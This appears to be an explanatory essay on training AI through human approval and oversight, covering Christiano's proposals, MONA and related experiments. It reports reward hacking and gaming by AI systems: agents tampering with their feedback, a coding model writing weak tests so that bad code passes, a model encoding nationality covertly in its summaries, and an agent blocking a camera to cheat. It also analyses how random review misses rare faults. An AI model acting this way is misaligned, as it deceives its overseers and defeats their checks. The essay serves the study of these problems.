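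Another danger is that a draft influences the judgment of the person who reads and rates it. Christiano's agent can learn from Hugh's ratings of actions it did not take. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) develops this into a training method in which the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, carries out one and asks for a rating of the other.

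Suppose the reader's considered rating is 0.7 for a plain draft and 0.6 for a flattering one, but reading flattery lifts her mood and adds 0.3 to any rating she then gives. If she rates the draft she has just read, the flattering one scores 0.9 and the plain one 0.7. If the program instead sends flattering drafts half the time and asks about a separately chosen draft, her mood adds an average of 0.15 to both kinds, so the plain draft scores 0.85 and the flattering one 0.75.

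Uesato and colleagues prove that their method gives the correct training signal on average when the distortion adds the same amount to every rating. In a 3D simulation, their agents did the task well without tampering with the feedback, while standard agents tampered. Articles are harder because the reader has to read a draft to rate it. If flattery raises only the rating of the draft that contains it, separating the two drafts doesn't help.

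### Asking about a small share of the drafts

The rule needs a good predictor of considered ratings, which take people a lot of time to give. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano suggests training an evaluator to predict these ratings while another system learns from the evaluator's scores. He also recommends active querying and learning from unlabelled data. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used a learned evaluator to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of short clips, and their feedback covered less than 1% of the agents' interactions.

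*Human in counterfactual loop* describes how to choose which decisions a person reviews. Before each decision, the system has a small random chance, such as 0.001%, of consulting a person, who may answer long after the decision. Whether or not it does, it acts on its prediction of what the person would say if consulted. At that rate, a reader who gets one article a day would review one about every 274 years. The scheme therefore suits services that make huge numbers of decisions and can share what they learn.

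The reviews also provide training data. Christiano explains in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that choosing drafts for review at random, after the system has decided, keeps the training cases from differing systematically from the rest. The system must not be able to predict which drafts people will review, or it could learn to behave well only on those.

Random review can still miss rare faults. Suppose a program writes 10,000 drafts and people review a random 1% of them, or 100. If five drafts contain an invented quotation, each has a 99% chance of escaping review. The chance that all five escape is

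0.99⁵ = 0.951,

or about 95%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, people would have to review about 4,500 drafts. If the program keeps writing and the fault stays equally common, readers will receive about 99 invented quotations, on average, before a review catches one. Common faults are much easier to find: if 500 of the 10,000 drafts were faulty, the chance of missing them all would be only about 0.6%.

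Christiano gives a more extreme calculation in *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*. A system answers 100,000 questions a day, and a person checks one at random. He assumes that, over all the questions it ever trains on, the system's predictions are at most 10 bits worse than those of an adequate predictor. On a bad day, its predictions for all 100,000 questions might together be only one bit worse, so a random check reveals an average of 1/100,000 of a bit. In the worst case, the system could have a million bad days (10 × 100,000) before it learned enough.

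The system can learn much faster by asking the person about cases where plausible models disagree. Christiano says that if the system keeps an explicit collection of models and at least one in 1,000 is adequate, standard techniques can limit the number of bad days to 1,000. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes a similar learner that consults a person only when the models that have done well so far disagree. The ensemble Branwen proposes for emulating one person works in much the same way. Guarantees like Christiano's are hard to extend beyond small collections of models and linear predictors. A large neural network does not provide a list of alternative models to compare.

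In the example of the invented quotations, 100 reviews of the most disputed drafts could catch all five if the models disagree about them, but will catch none if every model confidently approves them. A publisher could split the reviews evenly between disputed and random drafts. The random half would have only about a 2.5% chance of finding a quotation that all the models missed, but it would give an unbiased estimate of how common other faults were.

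### A draft that deceives the reader

The reader may approve an article because it misled her. A program that searches for the highest predicted rating might find that article because the simulator correctly predicts her mistake.

Christiano replies that the agent's internal decisions could be approval-directed too. The reader might approve a finished article containing a false claim, but she would reject the step "look for a claim she will believe without checking". A program that took only approved steps would not make that search, so it would no longer maximise her approval of the finished article, which Christiano considers an improvement.

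However, she can also misjudge a step, especially if the program makes it sound harmless. Modern generators are harder to judge this way because their internal calculations do not come as a list of steps she could rate. In the original essay, Christiano thought it would be difficult to find approval-directed agents by testing black boxes for good behaviour, though he later became more optimistic. He thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without creating goals inside it.

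### A draft the reader cannot check

Sometimes an overseer sees nothing wrong because the agent knows something she does not. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives the example of an agent that solves a Sudoku and shows only part of its solution. Even an overseer who is better at Sudoku may be unable to tell whether that part belongs to a full solution. Similarly, a program can easily plagiarize an obscure book, but a reader would have to find the book to notice.

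A large penalty could compensate for rare detection. If copying raises an article's rating by 0.2 and the reader detects it 1% of the time, the penalty must exceed 20 to outweigh that gain on average. William Saunders explores this kind of idea in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, and warns that one version would favour actions whose faults are hardest to detect. Under that version, a program might copy from even more obscure books.

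Christiano would make the overseer more capable as the agent improves. In a later essay on "act-based" agents, also on Arbital, he argues that people need only be capable enough to evaluate the system's decisions, even if they need a few days to evaluate one that the system made in seconds. They could also use earlier agents as assistants.

Using several assistants helps less if they all make the same mistakes. Three independent checkers that each miss 20% of plagiarised articles would all miss the same article only 0.8% of the time, but three copies of one checker could all miss it 20% of the time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises this concern about AI agents that do alignment research, because shared weights, data and training can make their outputs more correlated than people's. It also warns that the agents' solutions may depend on arguments people cannot evaluate.

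### Approval for what is easy to judge

A reader can quickly judge whether an article on housing policy is clear, but checking its accuracy may take an hour. If she rates quickly, she might give a simple article 0.7 and a more accurate but difficult one 0.5. After an hour of checking, she might give the difficult one 0.9. A simulator that learns from her quick ratings will score the simple article higher, even if it predicts those ratings perfectly.

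Christiano's answer is to collect fewer ratings and spend longer on each. In a hundred hours, the reader could give 2,000 three-minute ratings or 100 one-hour ratings. By the earlier estimate of 20 answers per weight, 100 ratings are enough to learn only about five weights. That is a serious drawback, but more quick ratings would not correct an error that the reader makes every time she hurries. A program could use quick ratings to learn her taste in style and save the long ones for accuracy.

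Even an hour of thought may not help with questions that nobody knows how to settle. Thinking for much longer risks changing the overseer's priorities, so Christiano prefers to predict what someone would say after a few hours under normal conditions, rather than after an extreme process of reflection.

### Drafts unlike the ones she has judged

The simulator may also fail on unfamiliar drafts. Christiano argues that even a rough model of people is enough to avoid the worst actions, because it can predict that people would not approve of being killed or manipulated. In the comments on his essay about act-based agents, he reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher. A predictor might learn that people approve of whatever maximises some measure of value, get the measure slightly wrong, and choose a terrible action. Christiano replies that this would be an obviously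 bad prediction of human behaviour, so a capable predictor should at least be uncertain about it.

Ryan Carey, commenting on the same essay, thinks the reassurance applies to the kinds of actions people normally take. An agent that searches for the highest rating may find an extreme action that nobody anticipated. The over-optimisation experiments support Carey's concern.

Christiano's safeguard is to include "consult Hugh" among the possible actions. Suppose the reader rates an approved article 1, a rejected one 0 and being asked first 0.8. The program will ask her whenever it estimates that its best draft has less than an 80% chance of approval. But if the simulator wrongly gives a bizarre draft a 99% chance, the program will send it without asking. Christiano therefore recommends that, when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even when Arthur knows the answer.

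### An overseer who cannot foresee the consequences

An article can have effects that neither the reader nor the simulator anticipates. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn Christiano's idea into a method for training agents that act in several steps. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, it maximises

immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

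where the approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. Rewards from later steps do not count, whereas PASTA's training did count them.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a language model that wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned reward for correct tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on separate tests. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided whether to approve them. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, it learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary.

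The overseer did not have to detect either trick. An agent learns a two-step trick only if the first step is rewarded for what the second achieves, and MONA removes that reward. The article writer would no longer be rewarded for changing a reader's taste today to get easier approvals next month, but it would still be rewarded for an article that flatters her today. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve this kind of sycophancy, which takes only one step.

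MONA also gives up good plans whose value the overseer can't see in advance. Suppose a dull explanation of planning law would make the next ten articles much more useful. Ordinary training could reinforce the explanation because of those later approvals, but MONA would do so only if the overseer foresaw the benefit. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and do not recommend MONA for current ones. They also cite Richard Ngo's objection that a model trained only on immediate rewards may still learn to pursue long-term aims.

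*RLHS* (2025) takes almost the opposite approach: it shows evaluators simulated outcomes before they give feedback. A person might like a chatbot's advice until she sees what would happen if she followed it. In three simulated consultancy tasks and experiments with people, this made the advice more useful than immediate feedback did, and satisfaction stayed high. Farquhar and colleagues argue that feedback based on outcomes can bring back multi-step tricks. When they based approval in the loan experiment on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the trained model again learned to signal nationality through tone. Simulated outcomes may therefore help a reader judge a single piece of advice, but they are riskier for training an agent that can influence those outcomes over many steps.

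In most of these experiments, the researchers specified the approval, but a preference simulator has to learn it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested learned approval in a small grid world where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
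| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The absence of cheating in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely does anything has little chance to cheat. Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and mostly ran each configuration once. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or learn to exploit mistakes in the learned approval.
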